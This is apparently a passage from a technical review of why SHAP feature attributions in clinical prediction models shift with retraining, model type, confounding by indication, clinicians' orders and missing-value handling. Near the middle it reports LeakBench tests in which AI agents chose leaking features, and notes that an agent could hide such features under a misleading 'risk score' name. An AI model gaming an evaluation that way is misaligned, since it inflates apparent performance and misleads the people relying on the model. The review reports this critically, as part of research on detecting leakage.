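For boosted trees, the effect of the seed depends on whether training uses random sampling. Caraker and colleagues found that 50 XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical feature rankings when every tree used all the rows and columns, because nothing random remained. When the models instead sampled 80% of the training rows in a breast tumour dataset with 30 features, 102 of the 435 feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between models.

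High correlation alone did not make features swap places often. In a version of the experiment that also varied the training and test patients, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of about 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important in the models than the other.

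Tsai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer* that features of similar importance can change rank when XGBoost is retrained with the same settings. To account for this, they averaged SHAP results over 15 retrained models before ranking the features.

### The patients in the training set

Training on different patients can change a ranking even when the seed is fixed. Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's internal sampling and gave each of 50 models a different 80% of the data. This made 45 pairs of features unstable, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and only the internal sampling varied.

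*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) uses the Framingham heart data to compare SHAP rankings across the models in a bagged ensemble, each trained on a different random sample of the patients. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the top two features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. A researcher who trained only one of these models could therefore reach very different conclusions about blood pressure depending on the sample.

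In a larger experiment on heart disease, described in *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations*, Huang and Huang (2023) split 918 patients into training and test sets 10,000 times, with 70% for training, and fitted XGBoost each time. The AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.947. Angina's share of the gain, a tree-based measure related to Gini importance, ranged from 0.225 to 0.456. They conclude that a feature can be twice as important with one training set as with another. This difference is less alarming than it first appears, because it compares the extremes of 10,000 splits and concerns gain rather than SHAP values.

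But the lowest and highest of 10,000 results are extreme cases. The table shows the middle 90%.

| Feature | Share of gain, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Angina | 0.288 to 0.383 |
| Cholesterol | 0.209 to 0.269 |
| Maximum heart rate | 0.114 to 0.165 |
| Age | 0.082 to 0.124 |

The ranges for angina and cholesterol don't overlap, so angina had the larger share in at least 90% of the runs. Maximum heart rate and age could more easily have swapped places. The study measured variation in gain, not SHAP values, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP. It also probably understates how much two separate hospitals would differ, because any two of its training sets shared about 70% of their patients.

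Changing the training patients can also change a model's prediction for the same person, and the SHAP values with it. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measured how much predictions varied in simulated data and in GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart attack patients. Predictions for the same person varied more between neural networks than between logistic regressions. When the training patients varied, predictions varied less with 5,000 patients than with 500. Decisions changed most often for people whose risk was close to the treatment threshold.

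### The type of model

Different types of model can produce different attributions however much data they are trained on. In a tree, a feature's marginal SHAP value can depend on the patient's other results, as when high urea got a much larger attribution in patients who also had high creatinine. A logistic regression with no interaction term between the two, explained in log-odds, gives the same urea result the same attribution whatever the patient's creatinine.

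*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP values differ between models on 24 public datasets, three of them medical. The study compared four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, using only cases where all five predicted the same class. For each case, it calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP values.

Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features.

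Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may have other causes. Two models can predict the same class with very different risks, such as 51% and 99%, if both are above the cut-off. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. If these used different value functions or output scales, the SHAP values could differ for that reason alone.

Thackshanaramana tried to rule out training variation by giving the models identical training data. Attributions from XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression averaged only 0.369. The paper concludes that training variation explains none of the gap. But XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns by default. If this experiment used the default settings, as the main one did, the correlation between seeds had to be 1.000 because changing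 the seed reproduced the same model.

The results for neural networks also suggest that model type does not determine the explanation. The explanations from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, not much higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree model.

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared three types of model on records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia: a lasso logistic regression, boosted trees and a convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input. The two tasks were to predict whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days and whether an adult would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours.

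For readmission, the number of previous inpatient stays ranked first in all three explanations. For deterioration, length of stay ranked first and oxygen saturation second for both the logistic regression and the boosted trees, while the neural network's top two features were level of consciousness and oxygen flow rate. Oxygen saturation was the only feature in the top five for all three models.

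Brankovic and colleagues changed the explanation method along with the model, so their comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the models. They used coefficients for the logistic regression, SHAP for the boosted trees, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which assigns credit to features by working backward through the layers, for the neural network. Coefficients and SHAP values are different quantities even for the same model, because a coefficient measures the effect of one unit of a feature, while mean absolute SHAP also depends on how much the feature varies among patients.

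### Sampling error in SHAP itself

An explanation can change even when the model doesn't, because KernelSHAP samples subsets of features and marginal SHAP samples background patients. To separate this sampling error from differences between models, Caraker and colleagues used the breast tumour data to explain one fixed neural network 20 times, each time with a different background sample. They compared the results with those from 20 separately trained networks.

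| What changed | Pairs of features that often swapped places |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 | 47 of 435 (11%) |
| Background sample of 200 | 18 of 435 (4%) |
| The neural network | 380 of 435 (87%) |

Sampling error was a much smaller problem than retraining, and using more background patients reduced it further. Changing the background sample never made the perimeter and area features swap places, but they swapped in 40% of the comparisons between networks. An analyst who repeats the SHAP calculation on one model and gets the same ranking has checked only for sampling error, and the ranking could still change if the model were retrained.

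### Making a model fairer can change its explanation

Hospitals sometimes retrain a model to make its errors more equal between groups of patients. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) tested how this affects SHAP rankings. The method penalised differences in true and false positive rates between Black and non-Black people. It was applied to models of urinary tract infection in young children, bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, and reoffending.

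The table shows the rank correlation between mean absolute SHAP values before and after the correction for the two medical tasks. A value of 1 means the feature ranking did not change.

| Model | Urinary infection (7 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The feature ranking changed most for the neural network for urinary infection, but the share of infections that model detected fell from 53% before the correction to 1.5% afterwards, so the new ranking explains a model that no hospital would use. The XGBoost result is more informative, although that model's AUROC also fell, from 0.78 to 0.73.

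The study's significance tests don't reliably show which rankings changed. They test whether the old and new rankings are unrelated, and Anderson and Visweswaran treat a failure to rule this out as evidence of a significant change. With only seven features, the test can fail to rule it out even when the rankings are quite similar. Anderson and Visweswaran count a correlation of 0.82 as a change for XGBoost on urinary infection, but as stable for XGBoost on bleeding in non-Black patients, where there are 210 features.

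The study also compared only one original model with one corrected model in each case. It did not use ordinary retraining as a control, so it cannot show how much of the reordering came from the fairness correction rather than from retraining itself. Some reordering may be desirable. For example, the infection data included race as a feature, and a successful correction might well make the model rely less on race.

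### Faithful to which model?

The explanations may have changed because the models changed. In the three-model example, each set of marginal SHAP values correctly reflects its own model's coefficients. Watson and colleagues similarly checked how well the SHAP values matched each of their neural networks' responses to altered inputs, found only small errors, and attributed the inconsistency to the networks themselves.

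Marginal values are useful for auditing one deployed model. If the laboratory's machine starts to report the second test one standard deviation too high, the score stays the same in the first model, rises by 0.5 in the second and falls by 1 in the third. A hospital needs to know which of these will happen in the model it uses, and the marginal values indicate which. The conditional values would not show the difference because they are nearly the same for all three models.

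A hospital that uses SHAP to audit a model for discrimination should examine the model it uses and repeat the audit whenever it retrains that model. Caraker and colleagues argue that correlated features make such audits no better than a coin flip. In their example, two auditors train the same type of model with different seeds and disagree about whether it relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Their conclusion goes too far because the auditors have examined two different models. If a hospital uses only one of them, the other's ranking is irrelevant.

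Explanations for individual decisions are harder to judge. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with 25 XGBoost models and found that 43.2% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on the model. Each reason could be an accurate account of one model's calculation. That would be enough for a doctor who wants to know what raised a patient's score, but not for one choosing what to treat, because the main reason could change at the next model update even if the patient had not changed.

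Even if SHAP values accurately describe one model, that doesn't justify a claim about disease. Suppose a paper reports that the second test protects patients, but the same test looks harmful in an equally accurate model. Then the data aren't enough to tell which is right, and the published answer may depend on the random seed or on which patients were in the training set.

Agreement between retrained models would remove that objection, but the claim could still be false because the models all learn from the same records and can all repeat the same mistake. For example, retraining would not remove the confounding by indication that can make vasopressors look harmful.

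## Medication records and other traces of clinicians' decisions

A vasopressor can look harmful because doctors order it for patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. The record stores the order and the infusion. In the training data, patients with such an entry die more often, so the model learns to predict a higher risk for the next patient who has one. SHAP then attributes the increase to the drug.

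This attribution can accurately describe the model, and it reflects a bedside doctor's judgment that the patient was seriously ill. But it does not measure the drug's effect, which would require comparing treated patients with equally ill untreated ones.

### Confounding by indication

Doctors have a reason, or indication, for each prescription, and the reason usually affects the outcome too. In a made-up hospital with 1,000 patients, a drug lowers everyone's risk of death, and doctors mostly give it to the severely ill:

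| Patient group | Patients | Received the drug | Risk with the drug | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 | 160 | 40% | 50% |
| Less ill | 800 | 40 | 2.5% | 5% |

Of the 200 treated patients, 65 die (32.5%). Of the 800 untreated patients, 58 die (7.25%). A model whose only input is the drug entry learns these two rates. The average risk is 12.3%, so a treated patient gets a SHAP value of +20.2 percentage points for the drug. Yet without the drug, 82 of the 200 treated patients would have died instead of 65.

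Now suppose the record also shows exactly how ill each patient was, and the model learns all four risks in the table. For a severely ill patient who received the drug, the attribution depends on the version of SHAP:

| Model inputs | SHAP version | Attribution to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drug only | Marginal or conditional | +20.2 points |
| Drug and severity | Marginal | −5.2 points |
| Drug and severity | Conditional | +9.1 points |

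The conditional value is still positive because someone who knew only that the patient received the drug would guess that the patient was severely ill. The marginal value has the right sign but is only about half of the drug's true effect on this patient (−10 points), because it averages that effect with the smaller effect in less ill patients.

Even the sign is right only because, in this example, severity is the only reason for prescribing and the record measures it perfectly. Real records measure severity imperfectly. For instance, a patient on a vasopressor may have a normal blood pressure reading, and the infusion is then the main evidence of how ill they are.

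Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, predicted whether the circulation of patients with septic shock would stabilise between 6 and 24 hours after they started a vasopressor. SHAP put the intensity of vasopressor treatment among the major predictors, along with blood pressure, lactate clearance and kidney function. All the patients received a vasopressor, so this feature separates higher doses from lower ones. That complicates its interpretation, because doctors raise the dose when blood pressure doesn't respond.

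The dose is also part of the outcome, because a patient counted as stable only if the average dose in the later period was no higher than in the first six hours. A high early dose makes that condition easier to meet, so part of the attribution may come from the definition and not from the patient's illness. Lu and colleagues warn that SHAP does not establish treatment effects, and say that their model does not measure how well patients respond to vasopressors.

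The same problem occurs outside intensive care. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, notes that its most influential SHAP features may be markers of severe disease or complicated treatment.

### Treatment that hides a risk

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. In the 1990s, a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

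According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the data reflect only the 5% death rate.

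The low prediction is correct as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. But the project's goal was to use the models to decide whom to send home, and sending these patients home would have taken away the care that made the prediction correct.

The project's neural networks predicted better than its simpler models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered them too risky to use on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

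Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients. They used an additive model, which has a risk graph for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and adds up a patient's values from all the graphs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the last two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care.

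In an additive model without the pair graphs, the height of a feature's graph is its marginal SHAP value in log-odds. SHAP could therefore reveal a similar pattern in a neural network, but correcting it would be harder than in the additive model, where an expert can flatten or redraw the asthma graph. Someone could delete the asthma column and retrain the network, but it might learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

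The additive model's 46 features did not include intensive care. Removing treatments from the inputs would not have prevented the error, because treatment had already changed which patients died.

### Orders that nearly give away the outcome

Some entries come so close to the outcome that the model mostly detects what staff already know. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care.

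In sepsis, clinicians' orders can be part of the outcome's definition. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, a patient has sepsis if their organs begin to fail around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders. For example, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a body fluid culture close in time to the first of at least two doses of antibiotics. A model that has antibiotics as an input therefore uses part of the definition of the outcome it predicts.

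Epic, a company that sells health record software, supplies a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals use. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

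In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When Kamran and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first of these orders, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model identified one in five cases, and 95% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

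The drop came partly from losing the orders and partly from the model having less data earlier in the stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the study used each stay's highest score before the cut-off, and an earlier cut-off leaves fewer chances for a high score.

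Version 2 did much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, and its AUROC hardly fell when they moved the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston.

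| Study and model | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before orders |
|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, Epic version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Kamran and colleagues, comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Wong and colleagues, Epic version 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Epic version 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 (before the first lactate order) |

Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 in predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This offers only limited reassurance. They dated Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so most predictions made before sepsis were also made before those orders.

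Their lactate result is also hard to interpret. The AUROC fell, but the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. (The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when more of the patients flagged as high-risk have the outcome.) The cut-off may have changed which patients the study was comparing. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn that such a drop in AUROC therefore cannot directly measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed.

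Published AUROCs for version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Kamran and colleagues got a similar range at one hospital by changing only the cut-off. A SHAP chart that ranks antibiotics first could accurately explain a model that is useless before treatment starts.

Yang and colleagues separate this problem from data leakage, where a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. An antibiotic order may already be in the record when the model runs, so using it is not leakage. But a prediction that relies on the order cannot help a doctor who hasn't yet suspected an infection.

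True leakage can greatly improve a score. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of hospital deaths in which the AUPRC rose from 0.242 to 0.444 after the model received later complications, procedures and length of stay. The paper also reports tests in which automated systems chose the features for a mortality model. A simple program that added whichever feature most improved the score chose leaking ones. Two AI agents, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra, also chose leaking features in all ten of their runs, but in none of ten when the instructions told them to predict at admission.

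### How well clinicians' decisions predict by themselves

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can perform without physiological measurements. They used billing data on 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data list what staff did and used, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For one heart attack patient, the first day's charges include an echocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a marker of heart damage), aspirin and heparin.

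They trained models on three sets of inputs. The first had only demographic data, such as age, sex and type of insurance. The second added information from admission, such as the admitting doctor's specialty and whether the patient came through the emergency department. The third added all charges from the first calendar day. The table compares models trained on the third set with a published benchmark that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

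| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinicians' shoulders" and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first beat these figures.

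The two sets of models used data from different patients and hospitals, which limits the comparison. The benchmark also had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing model had only 30 minutes for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The benchmark's developers used far more computing power and tuned it separately for each of two hospitals, and the table shows the better of its two results for each outcome. These differences probably make the billing model look worse than it would in a fair comparison. But the billing model was trained on millions of stays, while the benchmark had data from 216,221 patients.

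The gap for death is also larger than it looks, because the chance of ranking a pair of patients wrongly falls by more than half, from 11% with charges to 5% with full records.

Similar scores don't show that the full-record model relies on clinicians' decisions. Charges and laboratory results carry overlapping information, just as creatinine and urea do, so a model could reach a high AUROC using mainly one or the other. The study did not include a model with only physiological measurements, which would have helped to show which source mattered more. Charges also aren't a pure record of judgement, since many are for routine care, and the third model also had the patient's age as an input.

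A second experiment somewhat supports their interpretation. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted better for those patients than one trained on everyone. The same order can mean different things in different illnesses, so it makes sense that a model trained on orders would predict better when its patients share a diagnosis.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how a model that relies on orders could mislead a doctor. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still predict a high risk because the test was ordered.

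### Drugs and laboratory values trade credit

A drug and the laboratory value it treats often carry the same information, so SHAP attribution can shift from one to the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients had low potassium in the morning. Their risk of death is 20%, compared with 5% for everyone else. Doctors gave potassium supplements to 90 of the 100 and, as a precaution, to 10 others. By the last test of the day, everyone's potassium is normal. The supplements do not affect the risk of death.

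If the model has only the last potassium value and the supplement entry, only the supplement entry indicates that the patient's potassium had been low. The model predicts a risk of 18.5% for patients who received the supplement, 12 points above the average of 6.5%, and SHAP attributes all 12 points to the supplement. A reader might conclude that potassium supplements are dangerous and that potassium levels don't matter in this hospital.

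If the researcher adds the day's lowest potassium, the model can use that instead of the supplement. For a patient with low potassium who received a supplement, marginal SHAP then gives 13.5 points to the lowest potassium and none to the supplement, while conditional SHAP gives 7.5 to the lowest potassium and 6 to the supplement. Changing how the blood test is summarised therefore reduces the supplement's attribution from 12 points to 0 or 6, depending on the SHAP method.

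An insulin entry may indicate that the patient has diabetes or that glucose was high earlier in the day, and the insulin itself lowers the next glucose reading. Doctors also sometimes give insulin to treat high potassium, so the entry may instead reflect a potassium result. SHAP may give insulin little credit if the model already has the highest glucose reading and a diabetes code, but may rank it near the top if the model lacks them.

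### Rare drugs with large effects

Like any feature that matters to only a few patients, a rarely used drug gets a low mean absolute SHAP, and a short formula shows how low. Suppose a fraction p of patients receive a drug, and its entry adds b points to the prediction whatever the other features are. The marginal SHAP value is b(1 − p) for patients with the entry and −bp for the rest. The mean absolute value is therefore

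p × b(1 − p) + (1 − p) × bp = 2p(1 − p)b

A drug that adds 20 points for 1% of patients scores only 0.40 when averaged over all patients, but 19.8 when averaged only over those who received it.

Caruana and colleagues saw this contrast in a second model, which used 3,956 features to predict readmission within 30 days. The most predictive features overall were counts of recent hospital visits. But for one patient with a predicted risk of about 93%, the top six features were all drugs from the last stay, including the chemotherapy drugs etoposide and doxorubicin. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, multiplying the predicted odds of readmission by about 4.7.

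The doses suggest that this patient's cancer was not responding well to treatment. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model has not learned this explanation and that a human expert has to infer it. They also suggest considering the largest contribution a feature can make for any patient when ranking features, which would help keep such drugs from being overlooked.

### When these signals are legitimate

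A hospital forecasting how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow has no reason to ignore today's vasopressor infusions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on clinicians' actions for such planning and for staffing. They also suggest comparing such a model with one that reads scans directly. If the model based on clinicians' actions predicts a low risk but the scan model predicts a high one, someone should look at the scan again.

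For models that advise clinicians, Yang and colleagues ask whether the information behind the model's performance is available when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model under those conditions. A model that relies on lactate results might work well for sorting patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis but fail on a ward where nobody has ordered the test.

SHAP can help find these signals. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* used a model to search Chinese clinical notes for reasons to protect patients against stress-related stomach damage. The researchers compared the model's top ten SHAP features with the 14 reasons in the guidelines. One feature, "anti-infection therapy", reflected notes about antibiotics rather than the presence of sepsis, the listed reason. *Interpretability-Guided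 Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) proposes such checks before and after training, because progress notes often mention discharge plans before the formal discharge.

A suspicious feature in a SHAP chart is a good reason to investigate, but Yang and colleagues caution that feature importance cannot be used to measure how much clinicians' judgement contributes to the model. Removing clinicians' orders from the data does not fully remove the influence of that judgement, because staff who suspect a problem may also take extra physiological measurements.

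Interpreting a SHAP chart also depends on accurate column names. In *LeakBench*, an agent could combine length of stay and procedures into a feature called "risk score". SHAP might rank that feature first without showing what it contained. Bao and colleagues found that a filter based on names missed disguised features, while a check that traced each feature back to its source columns and their times caught them.

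## Test timing, ordering frequency and missing values

Laboratory data, like drug orders, reflect clinicians' decisions. A result exists only because someone ordered the test, and clinicians order more tests, and at more unusual hours, for patients who worry them. A model can learn this pattern even if its inputs contain no drug orders or charges, and SHAP may then attribute the pattern's effect to the laboratory value.

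### How well the time of a test predicts survival

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the strength of this signal. They examined 272 laboratory tests using the records of all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 whom two large Boston hospitals treated in one year. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended. All their models adjusted for age, sex and race.

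For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the highest odds of death. The other 22 tests were associated with better survival. They included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

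Agniel and colleagues then picked one result per patient at random for each test, along with the previous result of the same test. They compared a model that used the two results with one that used only their timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap between the tests). They could make this comparison for 210 tests. For 174 of them, the results or the timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%). The gap was the best single predictor for 76 tests, the result for 56 and the hour for 47.

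The raw survival rates for the white blood cell count, which take no account of age, sex or race, show how large the differences can be. A normal count is usually good news, and over the whole day 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. The circumstances of the test could cancel or reverse this:

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
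|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so even a normal result at 4 am comes from a patient who was ill enough to need the test. The timing reflects how ill the patient was, so moving the blood draw to the afternoon would not improve survival.

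Early-morning tests come more often from inpatients, but this explained only part of the association with the hour. Some laboratory values also vary over the day for biological reasons, so the hour reflects more than what staff did.

The study deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, so it doesn't show that timing would predict better than a full set of laboratory results. When the models had only one result per patient, and therefore no gap between tests, the result and the hour of the test were the best single predictor about equally often (106 and 104 of 248 tests).

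### Counts, gaps and "measured" flags

Researchers often give a model explicit features for test timing, ordering frequency and missing values. These may include the hour of a test, the number of tests in the window, the time since the last test, or a flag that is 1 if the laboratory measured a value and 0 if it didn't. SHAP then gives each of these features its own attribution, under a name that a reader can recognise.

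In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025) used such flags in a study of 64,978 operations in Bern, 19% of which led to a bacterial infection. They first checked whether infected patients got more tests than uninfected patients with similar characteristics and operations. Doctors were more likely to order a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, for infected patients, and the odds ratio peaked at 6.06 on the seventh day after surgery. If half of the uninfected patients had the test that day, that ratio would mean about 86% of the infected patients did.

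Part of that peak probably comes from infections that doctors had already found, because the study identified infections from discharge codes, which do not give the day of onset. The result for the first day after surgery is more informative. In a model that included the flags, the most important feature on that day by Gini importance was whether anyone had requested a creatinine test, even though Gini importance is biased towards features with many possible values and this flag has only two. The flag's importance is unlikely to come from creatinine itself. Laboratories often run creatinine as part of a panel, so the flag may stand for the whole panel.

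Adding a flag for whether staff ordered laboratory tests can improve a model's predictions, even without the test results. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied an early warning system for hospital wards made by AITRICS, which employs several of the researchers. An experimental model trained on age and five vital signs had an AUROC of 0.831, and one trained on the same inputs plus the flag had an AUROC of 0.849.

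The gain is small, perhaps because vital signs already reflect much of what worries staff. The flag was also crude because it did not distinguish between tests. In the 6,039 hospital stays analysed, lactate was missing for 7.37% of the 217 patients who deteriorated and for over 80% of the rest. This means that more than 14% of patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with fewer than 0.4% of those without one. Some of this gap probably reflects the mix of wards, because about 64% of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where most patients are healthier and fewer need the test.

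Testing frequency can also affect features whose names don't mention timing. The highest creatinine of the day, for example, tends to be higher when more readings are taken. If readings varied independently around the same average, taking four instead of one would raise the expected maximum by about one standard deviation. Part of the SHAP attribution for "highest creatinine" may therefore reflect the number of tests.

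### How a fill value hides the signal

Informative missingness means that the absence of a measurement itself predicts the outcome. Many models cannot accept missing values, so researchers replace them with estimates in a step called imputation. The simplest method uses the same number for every missing value.

In a made-up example, a hospital measures lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, in only 300 of its 1,000 patients. The model's only input is lactate. The researcher fills in the other 700 values with the mean of the measured ones, 1.85 mmol/L. The laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place, so no real result equals 1.85. A decision tree can therefore isolate the untested patients with two splits, at 1.825 and 1.875.

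| Patient group | Patients | Risk of death | SHAP value for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured, filled in as 1.85 | 700 | 2% | −5 points |
| Measured, 1.8 or lower | 200 | 10% | +3 points |
| Measured, 1.9 or higher | 100 | 36% | +29 points |

The average risk is 7%. In the first row, SHAP attributes a 5-percentage-point reduction to a lactate of 1.85, but these patients' lactate was never measured. Their risk is low because they are the patients doctors saw no reason to test. The attribution describes the model exactly but carries no information about the patients' blood.

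The second row is just as misleading. Patients who had the test have an average risk of 18.7%, so the order by itself raises the expected risk by 11.7 points. A result of 1.2 then lowers it by 8.7 points, to 10%. SHAP shows only the net effect of +3 points, so a normal lactate appears to raise risk. If a cautious doctor tests one of the 700 untested patients and gets a normal result of 1.2, the predicted risk rises from 2% to 10%.

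Adding a "measured" flag to the inputs may or may not help. The tree first separates the patients with high lactate. For the next split, the flag and the cut at 1.825 divide the remaining 900 patients in exactly the same way, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer either. If it picks the cut, marginal SHAP gives the flag nothing and the lactate values stay as they were. If it picks the flag, the marginal SHAP values become:

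| Patient group | Credit to the flag | Credit to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured, filled in as 1.85 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Measured, 1.8 or lower | +5.6 | −2.6 |
| Measured, 1.9 or higher | +2.8 | +26.2 |

A normal result now lowers the risk, as it should. But the untested patients still get −3.0 for a lactate value that doesn't exist, because the model treats the fill value as a result that is not high.

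Some boosting programs, including XGBoost, accept missing values and learn during training which branch to send them down. This avoids filling in a made-up number, but SHAP still attributes any effect of the missing value on the prediction to the "lactate" feature.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found the same pattern in real intensive care data from MIMIC-II, an early version of the Boston database. They used an additive model, like the one that revealed the asthma pattern. One of its features, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Low values mean poor lung function, and values near 1,000 are healthy. In the model's graph for this feature, risk fell as the ratio rose, as expected, except for a sudden dip at about 323.

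The ratio was missing for 60% of the patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the mean of the measured ones, 323.6. Chen, Tan and colleagues explain that clinicians tend not to measure the ratio when a patient's oxygen level seems good, so the model learned to treat a value of 323 as a sign of health. The resulting dip in predicted risk barely affects the model's accuracy, because the prediction is right for the untested majority. But the model also assigns a low risk to a patient whose measured ratio is 323, even though that patient has impaired lungs.

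They also built an automatic check for a spike in the graph at a feature's mean, which flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features. A SHAP plot of the same model with lactate or the P/F ratio on the x-axis could also show such a spike, but a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP would not show it.

### More elaborate ways to fill the gaps

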